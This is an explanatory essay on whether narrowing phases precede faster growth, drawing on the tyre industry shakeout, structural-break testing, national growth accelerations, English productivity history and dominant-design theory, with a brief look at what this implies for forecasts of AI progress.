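# Narrowing phases before accelerating growth in technological and economic history

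## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Some accounts of technological and economic history describe an industry, a technology or a whole economy as passing through a narrow phase and then growing much faster than before. The narrow phase may be a fall in the number of rival firms, a shortage of one vital material, a long period of little or no growth, or a plague. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the idea becomes a forecast that AI will narrow, or has already narrowed, and that rapid growth will follow.

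No single literature tests this claim. Its parts come from industrial economics, economic history, growth theory and writing on AI, and a researcher who studies one part, such as the disappearance of small manufacturers, may have no view on another, such as plagues.

American tyre making looks like a good example of a narrowing phase. Goodrich produced the country's first pneumatic car tyre in 1896, and other firms kept entering the industry for a quarter of a century. Working mainly from trade directories, Buenstorf and Klepper, in *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, counted 157 producers in 1917 and 278 in 1922. The number fell to 122 by 1929 and reached its low of 49 in 1950. Economists call a sharp, lasting fall in the number of producers a shakeout. This one left an oligopoly, a market controlled by a few large firms, as Klepper and Simons (2000) describe in *The Making of an Oligopoly*.

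Tyre output rose by about two-thirds between 1922 and 1929, while the number of firms fell by more than half. *Labor Productivity in the Automobile Tire Industry* (Stern 1933), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives output of 40.9 million tyres in 1922, a peak of 77.9 million in 1928, and 68.7 million in 1929.

The fall in the number of tyre makers may have helped growth, if the large survivors made tyres more cheaply than many small firms could have. Growth may instead have pushed the small firms out. Or the number of tyre makers may have hardly mattered, since the number of registered cars more than doubled over the same seven years and they all needed tyres. The figures so far don't favour any one of these explanations over the others.

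### Four kinds of narrowing

Part of the difficulty is the word. "Narrowing" covers at least four different things.

Narrowing can mean fewer designs or fewer firms. Both happened in the tyre industry. In 1917 most motorists drove on tyres with a carcass of cross-woven fabric, and cord tyres, whose parallel threads rub against each other less, made up only 10% of sales. By 1925 nearly all tyres sold were cord tyres. A product architecture that most producers adopt in this way is called a dominant design. The two kinds of narrowing need not happen together, because many firms can share one design. Of the 162 producers in a 1920 trade listing that Buenstorf and Klepper examined, 122 already made cord tyres.

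Narrowing can also mean that one scarce input increasingly limits output. Such an input is a bottleneck, meaning that more of the other inputs adds little. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an informal survey of historical cases for the research group AI Impacts, mentions penicillin. The first apparatus for purifying the drug did not yield enough to save the first patient, and extra doctors or hospital beds would not have changed that. Every process has some scarcest input, so this counts as narrowing only if that input limits output more than it did before, for instance because the other inputs have become plentiful.

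A dip or plateau in measured growth is another kind of narrowing. In the hundred years before the first nuclear weapon in 1945, the energy released by a given mass of conventional explosive rose by 20%, or less than 0.2% a year. By 1960, on Korzekwa's figures, there were devices with a thousand times the energy density of that first weapon. This kind of narrowing requires only a long period of slow progress, without anything becoming fewer or scarcer. It is suspiciously easy to find, because the plateau and the later take-off come from the same series of numbers. Any acceleration looks like a plateau followed by a rise if the earlier growth was slow enough, so anyone who finds the acceleration has more or less found the plateau too.

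Finally, population can fall. The usual example is the Black Death, the plague that swept Europe in the mid-fourteenth century. World population has been growing since it ended, around 1350.

An industry shakeout, a drug shortage, a century of unremarkable explosives and a plague have little in common apart from the metaphor. A finding about one applies to another only if the same mechanism operates in both, and showing that requires a separate argument.

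### What counts as faster growth

The other half of the claim is about growth, which can mean either the absolute amount added in a year or the growth rate. The growth rate is the amount added in a year divided by the amount already there. Here, an acceleration means a lasting rise in the growth rate.

During the shakeout in the tyre industry, annual output rose by more tyres a year than before, but its growth rate roughly halved. Between 1914 and 1922 output rose from 9.0 million to 40.9 million tyres a year, an average gain of about 4 million a year and a growth rate of about 21%. Between 1922 and the peak of 1928 the average gain was about 6 million a year and the growth rate about 11%.

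We cannot tell from these numbers alone whether the shakeout helped, because young industries tend to slow down in proportional terms anyway and we would need to know how fast output would have grown if all 278 firms had stayed. Counting tyres also understates the growth in what drivers got for their money, since, according to Buenstorf and Klepper, a tyre lasted about 5,000 miles in 1920 and 10,000 in 1925.

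On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. The steepness of the line therefore shows the growth rate. Exponential growth, or growth at a constant rate, appears as a straight line, and a rise in the growth rate appears as an upward bend.

Exponential growth is misleading on ordinary graph paper. A quantity that grows by 7% a year doubles in about ten years. Starting from 100, it adds 7 in the first year; when it has reached 200 it adds 14 a year, and at 400 it adds 28. The curve seems to take off near the right-hand edge of the chart, wherever that edge is, even though the growth rate stays at 7%.

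Sometimes the growth rate rises. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the size of the quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. The curve reaches infinity at a definite date, T, and the growth rate at any earlier time t is 1/(T − t). A century before T, the rate is 1% a year; 50 years before, it is 2%; and 10 years before, it is 10%.

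*Doomsday*, published by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot in *Science* in 1960, fitted a curve of roughly this kind to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The fit held up surprisingly well for a while, but population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). By then the simple formula would have required growth of about 3% a year, and the actual rate had peaked at about 2.1% in 1968. A growth rate can stop rising after centuries of increase, and a curve that fits past data well doesn't show when that will happen.

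Single technologies and industries more often run into a ceiling. The standard picture is the S-curve: slow at first in absolute terms, then steep, then flat. In its simplest form, the logistic curve, a quantity x grows each year by the fraction

r × (1 − x/K)

where K is the ceiling and r, the rate parameter, is the growth rate when x is still tiny. Take a ceiling of 1,000 and a rate parameter of 0.5, and reckon in yearly steps.

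| Size of the quantity | Growth rate per year | Amount added in a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 49.5% | about 5 |
| 100 | 45% | 45 |
| 500 | 25% | 125 |
| 900 | 5% | 45 |
| 990 | 0.5% | about 5 |

The absolute increase is largest at 500, halfway to the ceiling, which is the curve's inflection point. Writers often use the term loosely for any turn to faster growth, but by the time a quantity on an S-curve reaches this point, its growth rate has already halved. Somebody who counts units will see a boom at 500, even though the growth rate has been falling from the start.

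Ordinary S-curve growth can look like an example of a narrow phase followed by a burst of growth. Suppose an industry loses half its firms when its output is 100 units, and then expands enormously. Its output grew by fewer than 45 units a year before the shakeout and later grows by 125 a year. An S-curve would have produced the same burst without a shakeout, and on a logarithmic scale the line never bends upwards.

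Real accelerations do occur, often when a new method replaces an old one. One of Korzekwa's examples is the average speed of crossing the Atlantic. It took roughly 300 years to double under sail and about 50 years with steamships, then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. Its growth rate rose from about 0.2% a year to 1.4%, and then to at least 3.5%. New methods do not always have this effect. Korzekwa's counterexample is computer hardware, where progress stayed remarkably smooth across major changes in the underlying technology.

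### Four conditions

With the terms fixed, the claim comes down to four conditions:

1. A measure of width falls. It may be the number of designs or firms, the supply of one input relative to what the others could use, measured growth, or population.
2. The growth rate later rises, and the rise lasts.
3. This order of events is commoner than it would be without the narrowing.
4. A mechanism links the narrowing to the faster growth.

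A sequence alone meets only the first two, however striking it is. Even for those, the investigator has to choose the measure of width before looking at what came next, because with enough measures to pick from, something will nearly always have shrunk. In tyres, the measures did not move together. The number of firms peaked in 1922, when the market was split almost evenly between fabric and cord. The investigator also has to limit how long after the narrowing the rise in growth can come. If a rise forty years afterwards counts as a success, very few cases will fail. The date of the rise should come from a statistical test for a break in the trend, because it is easy to misjudge by eye.

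Most collections of examples fail the third condition, which requires a comparison with industries that did not narrow. Suppose thirty industries narrowed and eighteen of them, or sixty per cent, sped up within twenty years. If sixty per cent of the industries that did not narrow also sped up, knowing about the narrowing would not have helped a forecaster. The comparison needs cases where narrowing did not lead to faster growth and cases where growth sped up without narrowing, but people rarely write histories of either.

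Industries without a shakeout may be hard to find for comparison. Jovanovic and MacDonald write in *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* that the number of firms first rises and then falls as the typical industry evolves. If nearly every industry has a shakeout, knowing that one occurred is little help in predicting which industries will grow fast.

The long-term rise in growth rates in modern history causes a similar problem. Korzekwa points out that technological progress sped up greatly between 1700 and 2000, at least until around 1950, and he allows that this might fully explain why rapid progress so often comes before a major advance. The same applies to narrowing, because when growth rates are rising generally, growth will tend to be faster after a shortage, a slump or a change of government than before it. A fair test would compare the industry or country with others over the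 same years.

The fourth condition guards against reversing cause and effect. Buenstorf and Klepper link the tyre shakeout to innovation around the cord tyre. If they are right, and the same innovation also raised sales, then the firms' disappearance was a by-product of the industry's progress and contributed nothing to it. A proposed mechanism should also imply something that can be checked besides the sequence it is meant to explain. For example, if settling on one design speeds up growth because firms can then risk buying specialised machinery, they should buy it after the design has settled and before growth speeds up.

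Of the writers who contribute to the composite claim, Korzekwa comes closest to stating a general pattern, but he acknowledges that his evidence is weak. He had not checked his patterns rigorously, and he thought there was a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong. Most of his cases began as crowd-sourced suggestions of sudden jumps in technology, which favoured advances with a clear measure of progress. The famous advances he looked at usually came after lesser-known ones, and it was the lesser-known ones that often followed a long stagnation. Even nuclear weapons came a few years after at least one notable improvement in conventional explosives. If AI follows the same course, he expects that progress before an important new capability is more likely to be accelerating than stagnant, which would make a plateau in AI poor evidence that a breakthrough was close.

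## How the start of faster growth is dated

The date when growth sped up should come from the growth figures alone. Anyone who already knows when the plague struck or the firms closed will tend to place the speed-up soon afterwards. To guard against this, some economists search a data series for a structural break, a date at which the parameters of its trend change. Others define faster growth in advance and count every case that meets the definition.

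### Searching for a break

The search works by comparing errors. Suppose an economy grew by 1, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 5% in ten successive decades. A straight trend on a logarithmic scale has a constant growth rate, so in the simplest version, fitting one trend to the whole period means taking the average, 3.5%. The first decade differs from that average by 2.5 percentage points and the second by 0.5. The squares of all ten errors add up to 28.5.

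The investigator now picks a trial date, say after the fifth decade, and takes a separate average on each side of it. The averages are 2% and 5%, and the squared misses add up to only 6. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so a smaller error proves nothing by itself. The F-statistic compares the improvement with the scatter that remains:

F = (28.5 − 6) / (6 / 8) = 30

The 8 is the number of decades less the two averages. The investigator then does the same for every other date.

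| Trial break after decade | Squared errors with two averages | F |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 18.9 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 22.7 | 2.1 |

The break after the fifth decade leaves the smallest errors, so that is the estimated date.

The economist Gregory Chow introduced this kind of comparison in 1960 for a date the investigator chose beforehand. In the same year Richard Quandt proposed taking the largest F over all possible dates. Nobody could judge that value properly until Donald Andrews worked out its distribution, in 1993 according to the documentation of the statistics program EViews. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, listed tests for a break of unknown date among the field's three major innovations of the previous fifteen years.

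The correction matters because a search turns up large F values by chance. Twenty unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real problem is milder but still serious. In a long series where only the average growth rate can change, F must exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level if the investigator chose the date in advance, and must reach almost 9 if the date is the one with the highest F in a search. The table's value of 8.9 would therefore be convincing for a date chosen in advance and borderline for one found by a search.

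A series may also break more than once. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, look for the set of dates that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors. Fitting every combination separately soon becomes laborious, since a series of 62 decades can be cut at three places in 35,990 ways. But the series contains only 1,953 unbroken stretches, so a computer can fit a trend to each one and then add up the errors for any combination. The investigator tests whether one break fits significantly better than none, then whether two fit better than one, and stops when another break does not improve the fit significantly.

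A test for a single break returns a best date even when growth speeds up gradually. Under hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate rises continuously, the test would reject constant growth and pick a year in which nothing in particular happened. A significant break is therefore evidence that the growth rate changed, but much weaker evidence that it changed suddenly.

### How certain the date is

An estimated break date normally comes with a confidence interval, which is a range of dates. If history could be rerun many times with new random disturbances, 95% intervals calculated the same way would contain the true date in 95% of the runs. One way to build an interval is to test each year as a possible break date and keep every year that the test does not reject.

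The width of the interval depends mostly on how large the break is compared with ordinary fluctuations. In the example, growth jumps by three points and the typical error is less than one point, so only the neighbouring decades are plausible alternatives. If growth had risen from 2% to 2.5% with the same scatter, almost any decade might have been the turning point. A longer series helps less than one might expect, because figures from 1300 cannot show whether a turn came in 1600 or 1620.

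Published confidence intervals can also be too narrow. According to Eo and Morley (2015), several studies found that the intervals from an influential method Jushan Bai derived in 1997 miss the true date more often than they should.

Estimated breaks are least reliable near either end of a series. If the trial date falls after the ninth decade of the example, the second average covers only one decade and fits it perfectly whatever happened, so a war or a run of good harvests can be mistaken for a new era. A real break near the end is also hard to detect, because there are few observations from the new period to compare with the old one. *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides by Hansen (2012), recommends leaving the first and last 15% of the observations out of the search. With a hundred years of annual data, that excludes any turn in the latest fifteen years. Conclusions about recent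 turns also tend to change from year to year, as new figures arrive and statistical offices revise old ones.

### A rule for national growth accelerations

A test of this kind asks whether a change in growth is too large to be chance, which is different from asking whether it is large. In a country with very steady growth, even a small rise may be statistically significant. In a volatile country, a rise that transforms living standards may fail the test. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, a working paper that the *Journal of Economic Growth* published in 2005, therefore chose fixed thresholds for the size of the change. An acceleration starts in a given year if it meets three conditions:

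1. Output per person grows by at least 3.5% a year over the eight years that begin with that year.
2. This growth rate is at least 2 percentage points higher than the rate over the eight years that end with it.
3. At the end of the episode, output per person is at least as high as its highest level before the episode began.

Several neighbouring years often qualify as the start of faster growth. Hausmann and colleagues then choose the year in which a break in the trend fits the data best, so their rule includes a small search for breaks.

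The third condition excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If a country's output per person falls from 100 to 70 in a civil war and then grows by 4% a year, it reaches 92 after seven years. That growth is fast, and much faster than during the war, so the country passes the first two conditions, but it fails the third because it is still poorer than before the war. Without the third condition, nearly every deep slump would seem to lead to an acceleration, and the claim that narrow phases come before faster growth would look true almost by definition. The condition is only a partial safeguard, because at 6% a year the same country would reach 105 and pass all three conditions, even though most of its growth made up lost ground.

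The rule identifies 83 accelerations starting between 1957 and 1992 among 110 countries with at least a million people. Sixty of those countries had at least one. A typical country had about a 25% chance of starting one in any given decade, and the average acceleration added 4.7 percentage points to annual growth. Because accelerations are fairly common under this definition, it is easy to find one in the decade or two after almost any event.

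Hausmann and colleagues call their thresholds defensible but arbitrary, and the number of episodes depends on them. Measuring growth over five years raises the number to 125, and measuring it over ten lowers it to 37. With the other settings unchanged, a growth threshold of 4% gives 68 episodes and a threshold of 3% gives 90.

The dating also depends on the source of the figures. The main results use the Penn World Tables, a standard set of national accounts. Hausmann and colleagues could repeat the exercise with World Bank data for 56 of the episodes. The starting year was the same in 25 cases, within two years in 15, and further away in six. In the other ten, the World Bank data showed no qualifying acceleration. The worst mismatch is Haiti in 1990. In the Penn data, its growth rose from −2.3% to 12.7% a year, the largest acceleration in the list, while in the World Bank data its economy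 was shrinking and then shrank faster.

The episodes also provide a rough test of whether growth lasts longer when it follows a slump. For 69 of them, later figures cover roughly the next decade. Growth in output per person stayed above 2% a year in 7 of the 15 accelerations that began after output per person had been falling, 18 of the 32 that began after growth of less than 2% a year, and 12 of the 22 that began after faster growth. That is about half of each group, so growth was no more lasting in countries where output per person had been falling than in those that had been doing well. The groups are small, and the comparison leaves out slumps that were not followed by an acceleration.

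Accelerations proved very difficult to predict. Hausmann and colleagues tried a set of likely causes: an unusually favourable change in export prices relative to import prices, a change of political regime, and economic liberalisation. They tested the resulting model on the same cases they had fitted it to, which should overstate its accuracy. Even so, the average predicted probability of an acceleration was only 10.1% for the years around actual accelerations, against 6.6% for the whole sample.

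About half of the accelerations came with a political regime change or within a few years of one. But regime changes are common, and only 13.6% of them had an acceleration alongside or soon after them, so looking only at accelerations makes regime change seem a better predictor than it is.

Economic liberalisation was somewhat better at predicting accelerations that lasted, while favourable export prices predicted only those that later faded. Overall, neither kind could be predicted well. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that most accelerations have country-specific causes, which are often small.

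### England from 1250 to 1870

National accounts allow this sort of counting only from about 1950. Writers who argue that a narrow phase led to modern growth usually look much further back, and England has the best records for this. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025) estimates when total factor productivity began to grow in England. Total factor productivity is output relative to a weighted total of inputs such as labour, capital and land.

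Nobody recorded productivity in the Middle Ages, so Bouscasse and colleagues infer it from wages and population. Their simplest model has only land and labour:

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the fixed amount of land, L is the amount of labour, and α measures how strongly output depends on land. The equation assumes that employers pay a worker what that worker adds to output. When more people work the same land, each adds less, and the wage falls. In logarithms, written as small letters, the equation becomes a straight line:

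w = φ − αl + a

Here φ is a constant. A change in population moves the economy along the line, while a change in productivity shifts the line. Productivity growth between two dates equals the change in the log wage plus α times the change in log labour.

That requires a value for α. A simple regression of wages on population would give a misleading value, because higher productivity can raise the population. Bouscasse and colleagues instead use the Black Death, which killed workers for reasons unrelated to productivity. They divide the change in log wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in log population and get a slope of 0.70. They skip the 1350s because a statute of 1351 tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. With a slope of 0.70, halving the labour force raises the wage by 62% even if productivity does not change.

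A chart of wages against population, decade by decade, shows this result most clearly. Between 1300 and 1450 repeated plagues halved the population, and wages rose steeply. Between 1450 and 1600 the population recovered and wages fell again. In 1630 the economy was back at almost exactly the same point as in 1300. If productivity had grown between those dates, the same number of people would have been earning more. From the seventeenth century the points begin to move up and to the right of the old curve as population and wages rise together, which can happen only if the curve itself shifts.

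Productivity growth was zero until about 1600, two and a half centuries after the Black Death. This estimate is not precise enough to distinguish zero from growth of 0.4% a decade, the rate implied by world population figures. Wages alone would suggest that growth accelerated much earlier, in response to the plague, because real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440. In the model, almost all of that gain came from having fewer workers on the same land, and it disappeared when the population recovered.

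To date the start of faster growth, Bouscasse and colleagues assume that average growth changed once between 1550 and 1800 and calculate the probability, given their model, that the change came in each decade. The probability jumps at 1600, stays high for the next two decades and then drops. In the simplest model, the chance that the change came before 1640 is 60%, and the chance that it came before 1680 is 73%.

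The second of these figures bears on the argument by the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown, laid the foundation for growth by making property secure. If faster growth began in 1600, it started almost a century too early for the Revolution to have caused it. The simplest model leaves roughly one chance in four that it began after 1600, although the fuller models also favour 1600.

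Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the later break, which represents the Industrial Revolution, at 1810 instead of searching for it. A conventional search could hardly have found it, since the series has 62 decades and Hansen's 15% rule would exclude break dates after roughly 1770. In the final estimates, productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% a decade after 1810.

### What happened to the break of 1810

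The size of the second acceleration depends heavily on how the model treats land. When the model includes only land and labour, productivity grows 4% a decade from 1600 and 19% a decade after 1810. Adding capital, such as buildings and machines, lowers these rates to 3% and 16%, because investment accounts for part of the growth. When Bouscasse and colleagues also let the importance of land fall after 1760, the rates drop to 2% and 5%.

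Coal explains that last step. Before steam power, most energy came from draught animals, human muscle and firewood, all of which needed land for feed, food or forest. In 1560 coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales. By 1850 total energy use was 28 times as large, and coal supplied more than nine-tenths of it. If land had remained as important as before, the rapid growth of labour and capital after 1760 should have raised land rents sharply, but they rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues put α at 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution in the model with capital, and they infer from the modest rise in rents that it had fallen to 0.29 by 1860.

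The assumed importance of land affects measured productivity through wages. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, yet real wages were higher at the end of the period, after a long stagnation. Using the pre-industrial estimates of land's importance, tripling the workforce would by itself cut wages by about 54% once capital had adjusted. A model that keeps land this important therefore requires an enormous rise in productivity to explain why wages rose. Using the estimates for 1860, the same tripling would cut wages by only about 39%, so a smaller rise in productivity is enough to explain the increase.

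The English economy grew just as fast under either treatment. The treatments differ in whether they count escaping the limits of land as productivity growth or as a separate change in the structure of production, which Bouscasse and colleagues regard as a matter of how detailed a model one uses. A break in productivity and a break in output are therefore different pieces of evidence about narrowing. An economy can speed up a great deal because one input no longer limits it, with only a modest change in measured productivity.

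The paper's successive published versions show how much such choices matter. The table gives each version's estimates of productivity growth per decade. All the versions put growth before 1600 at zero.

| Version | From 1600 to the second break | After the second break | Date of second break | Total rise, 1500 to 1850 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bouscasse and colleagues (2021) | 4% | 18% | 1810 | about 440% |
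| Bouscasse and colleagues (2023) | 3% | 6% | about 1760 | about 130% |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, final version | 2% | 5% | 1810 | 96% |

The main 2021 model had no capital and kept the importance of land fixed. The 2023 version added capital and let land's importance fall. It put the second break at about 1760, partly because that is a traditional date for the start of the Industrial Revolution and partly because estimates of England's capital stock begin then. In the final version, land still starts to lose importance after 1760, but productivity growth changes in 1810.

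The last reduction, from 3% and 6% to 2% and 5%, seems to come largely from the length of the working year. The 2023 version let the number of days worked vary, whereas the main estimate in the final version holds it constant. When Bouscasse and colleagues let it vary, using a series in which the working year lengthens greatly after 1600, they get 3% and 6% again. In the model, more days of work without a fall in wages imply higher productivity.

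Every revision kept the date of 1600, but the second acceleration shrank from more than four times the earlier growth rate to between two and two and a half times. In the 2021 version, Bouscasse and colleagues wrote that their results supported the idea of a revolutionary Industrial Revolution. A rate of 5% a decade, or about half a per cent a year, supports that idea much less.

### Other dates for the start of English growth

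The traditional account, in which growth began with the Industrial Revolution around 1800, had already lost support in the 1980s, when Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered the estimates of growth during those decades. Their lower estimates imply that Britain was already richer in the middle of the eighteenth century than historians had thought, and that substantial growth had therefore taken place earlier. For example, an economy that reached an output of 200 after seventy years of growth at 1.5% a year must have started from about 71, but if it grew at only 1%, it must have started from about 100.

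Stephen Broadberry and co-authors' estimates of British output per person, published in 2015, go back much further and show slow but steady growth from 1270 onwards. This could be consistent with zero productivity growth before 1600, because output per person can also rise when fewer people share the land, people work more days or they have more equipment. But it's not obvious that these changes account for all the growth in output per person before 1600.

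The population figures do not seem to explain the disagreement. Broadberry and co-authors estimate a smaller medieval population, but when Bouscasse and colleagues substitute those figures for their own, their productivity series hardly changes. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi combined the output figures of Broadberry and co-authors with new evidence on occupations. They found that output per worker in agriculture, industry and services began to rise around 1600, and that the share of workers in agriculture began a long fall at about the same time.

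Gregory Clark's estimates are the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Clark infers productivity from what the economy pays for its inputs. If everything an economy produces goes to workers, landowners and owners of capital, then a weighted average of real wages, rents and returns on capital can rise only when output per unit of input rises. In the resulting series, English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, so there is hardly any lasting growth whose start could be dated. This is hard to believe, because Robert Allen's separate estimates show agricultural productivity 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Clark himself thought that only measurement error could explain the swings in the series.

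Bouscasse and colleagues traced a fall of about 22% in Clark's estimates between the 1540s and the 1550s to a calculation error, which Clark corrected in a later version. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how each side weights and measures the inputs, because they share much of their evidence. Bouscasse and colleagues take their main wage series from Clark and build their population figures before 1540 on Clark's work with village and manor records. But Clark's method also needs land rents from the Middle Ages onwards. Bouscasse and colleagues consider the rent figures very noisy before the eighteenth century and use them only after 1760.

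## Fewer designs and fewer firms

England's records can show when its growth accelerated, but a single Industrial Revolution is not enough to show whether a narrow phase usually comes first. Economists have followed dozens of manufactured products from first sale to maturity, and some have argued that growth takes off once an industry settles on a single design.

### The dominant-design theory

William Abernathy and James Utterback argued in 1978 that when a product is new, nobody knows which version will sell. Firms therefore make many designs in small numbers, using skilled workers and general-purpose tools, and each unit is expensive. In 1900, for example, an American could buy a car powered by steam, electricity or petrol.

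At this stage firms avoid specialised machinery because it may soon become worthless. Suppose a machine costs $1 million, can make only one design and saves $400,000 a year. If there is a 50% chance each year that another design will replace this one, the machine will be useful for two years on average and save $800,000, less than it cost. If the chance is only 10%, the machine will be useful for ten years on average and save $4 million.

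Once most producers have settled on one design, specialised machinery becomes a good investment. Costs and prices fall, and sales grow. Utterback and Fernando Suárez extended the theory in 1993 to explain why firms disappear. In Buenstorf and Klepper's description of the extended theory, new firms can enter the market with an original product until the dominant design emerges. After that, success depends on managing production well, and firms that manage it badly leave the market. Even in this theory, the growth comes from agreeing on a design, and the loss of firms is a side effect.

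Anderson and Tushman, in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (1990), turned the theory into a repeating cycle. A breakthrough starts a period of competition between designs, which they call an era of ferment. This era ends when one design becomes dominant, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. They tested this on the cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputer (1958–1982) industries. Where patents did not matter much, a single standard generally followed each breakthrough. The breakthrough design never became the standard, and the design that did performed worse than the best available at the time.

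In all three industries, sales peaked after the dominant design had emerged. This does not establish that narrowing leads to growth, because it concerns the level of sales and not their growth rate. In an expanding market, almost any early event will come before peak sales. The finding leaves open whether sales grew faster after the dominant design emerged than before.

Anderson and Tushman's finding about technical progress is less favourable to the claim, because most of the progress they observed happened in the eras of ferment, before each industry had narrowed. The two findings are compatible, since a product's sales can keep growing while its performance improves slowly. But the finding about progress is the opposite of what we would expect if a technology's capabilities improved faster after its designs converged.

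### When growth is fastest

To find out when growth is fastest, we need output figures from the beginning of a product's life. Michael Gort and Steven Klepper's 1982 study collected such histories for 46 products and divided the life of a market into five stages. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, extended their work to 1991 using annual figures. Her 33 products include antibiotics, jet engines and artificial Christmas trees, but she had to leave out some that manufacturers had discontinued.

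For 25 of the 33 products, the fitted trend in the number of American producers rises and then falls. Agarwal also found output figures for 17 products, and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

log(output) = constant + b × age − c × age²

Age is the number of years since the product's commercial introduction. The slope of the curve is the growth rate:

growth rate = b − 2c × age

For antibiotics, b is 0.159 and c is 0.0015, so the growth rate starts at 0.159 and falls by 0.003 with each year of age. The table below shows output along the fitted curve, with output at introduction set to 1.

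| Years since introduction | Growth rate per year | Output | Amount added per year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 15.9% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 12.9% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 9.9% | 13 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 6.9% | 31 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 52 | 2.0 |

The number of antibiotics producers peaked 20 years after introduction. By then the growth rate of output had already fallen by more than a third, and it kept falling as firms left. The annual increase in output kept rising until about year 35, and output itself would peak only after year 50, after Agarwal's data end. Output therefore grew most in absolute terms after the shakeout had begun, as it can on an ordinary S-curve.

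Four other products have output figures that begin within two years of their introduction. Agarwal's coefficients give the following growth rates for them.

| Product | Age when firm numbers peaked | Growth at introduction | Growth at that peak | Growth ten years later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Electric shavers | 5 | 11.4% | 10.3% | 8.1% |
| Freezers | 10 | 7.4% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Phonograph records | 17 | 8.5% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
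| Jet engines | 18 | 11.6% | 0.8% | −5.2% |

Agarwal reports that mean growth across all 17 products fell from almost 28% in the first year to less than 5% thirty years later. The first figure is less certain because the output data for seven of the products begin at least 12 years after introduction (30 years for electric blankets), so their first-year growth rates come from extending the curve backwards. The two averages also seem to cover different products, since the coefficients reproduce the lower figure only without video recorders, which had been on the market for just 17 years. For the other 16 products, growth still falls from about 24% to about 5%.

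A more serious limitation for our purpose is that the curve's growth rate can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so it cannot represent a dip followed by a recovery. If an industry grew by 10% a year for ten years, by 2% a year during a ten-year shakeout and by 10% a year for the next ten, Agarwal's method would give constant growth of about 6% a year. The curve would still account for about 95% of the variation in the logarithm of output, so the close fits she obtained for most products do not rule out a dip and recovery.

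The regressions test whether growth was generally faster late in a product's life than early on. It was slower for every product except heat pumps, where the estimated rise was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of heat pump producers had not peaked when the data ended, so the only estimated rise in growth came before the number of firms began to fall.

Only two other products with output data, ball-point pens and video recorders, had no peak in the number of firms, and growth slowed sharply in both. Three products are too few for a proper comparison, but they suggest that growth slows with age whether or not the number of producers falls.

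### Why the tyre makers disappeared

Even when growth does not speed up, a shakeout might keep it from slowing as much as it otherwise would, depending on why the firms leave. Economists have studied the reasons most closely in the tyre industry, where they have proposed several causes and tested them against one another.

*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the tyre shakeout to the Banbury mixer, a machine patented in 1916 that blends rubber with chemicals. In Jovanovic and MacDonald's model, an invention of this kind raises the output at which a firm is most efficient. Suppose customers buy 40 million tyres a year and a firm is most efficient when it makes 150,000. There is room for about 267 firms of that size. If the most efficient output rises to 500,000 tyres, there is room for only 80 firms, or 120 if lower prices raise sales to 60 million. The firms that fail to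 master the new method have to leave.

Buenstorf and Klepper doubt that the mixer had such a large effect. It served only one of five production stages, all of roughly similar cost. Its maker sold it in different sizes and helped customers adapt it to their factories, so smaller firms should have been able to use it too. The largest tyre companies were also far bigger than efficient production required.

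Buenstorf and Klepper then checked whether tyre makers had to invent much to use the mixer. Among tyre-related patents issued between 1901 and 1930, they found 16 on rubber mixing that belonged to tyre producers, only six of them granted before 1925. Tyre producers held 65 patents that mentioned the cord tyre, 43 of them granted by 1925. This is good evidence that the cord was the harder technical problem to master. It is weaker evidence against the mixer's importance, because a machine that firms buy ready-made may change the best size of a factory without leading its users to patent anything.

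If the dominant-design theory is right, patents on production methods should rise sharply only after the design has settled. Buenstorf and Klepper think the best candidate for the event that settled tyre design is the balloon tyre of 1923, a wide, low-pressure tyre built on cords. But tyre makers' patents on processes and machinery had been climbing steeply since 1910 and had overtaken their product patents by 1915. In 1917, ten firms made cord tyres and nobody could be sure the design would win.

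Choosing an earlier date for the dominant design would do little to reconcile the theory with the evidence. American firms introduced the cord tyre only in 1910, so the surge in process patents began as soon as the future standard existed, long before the industry had settled on it. According to the theory, this investment should have followed the narrowing, but it came first.

Klepper proposed instead that large firms win because research is worth more to them. If a research project costs $1 million and cuts the cost of a tyre by 50 cents, a firm that makes 4 million tyres a year recovers its money in six months, while one that makes 100,000 needs 20 years. Early entrants have had longer to grow, so they do more research, reach lower costs and expand. As prices fall, entry stops and the latest, smallest firms leave. No single invention or choice of standard has to trigger this process.

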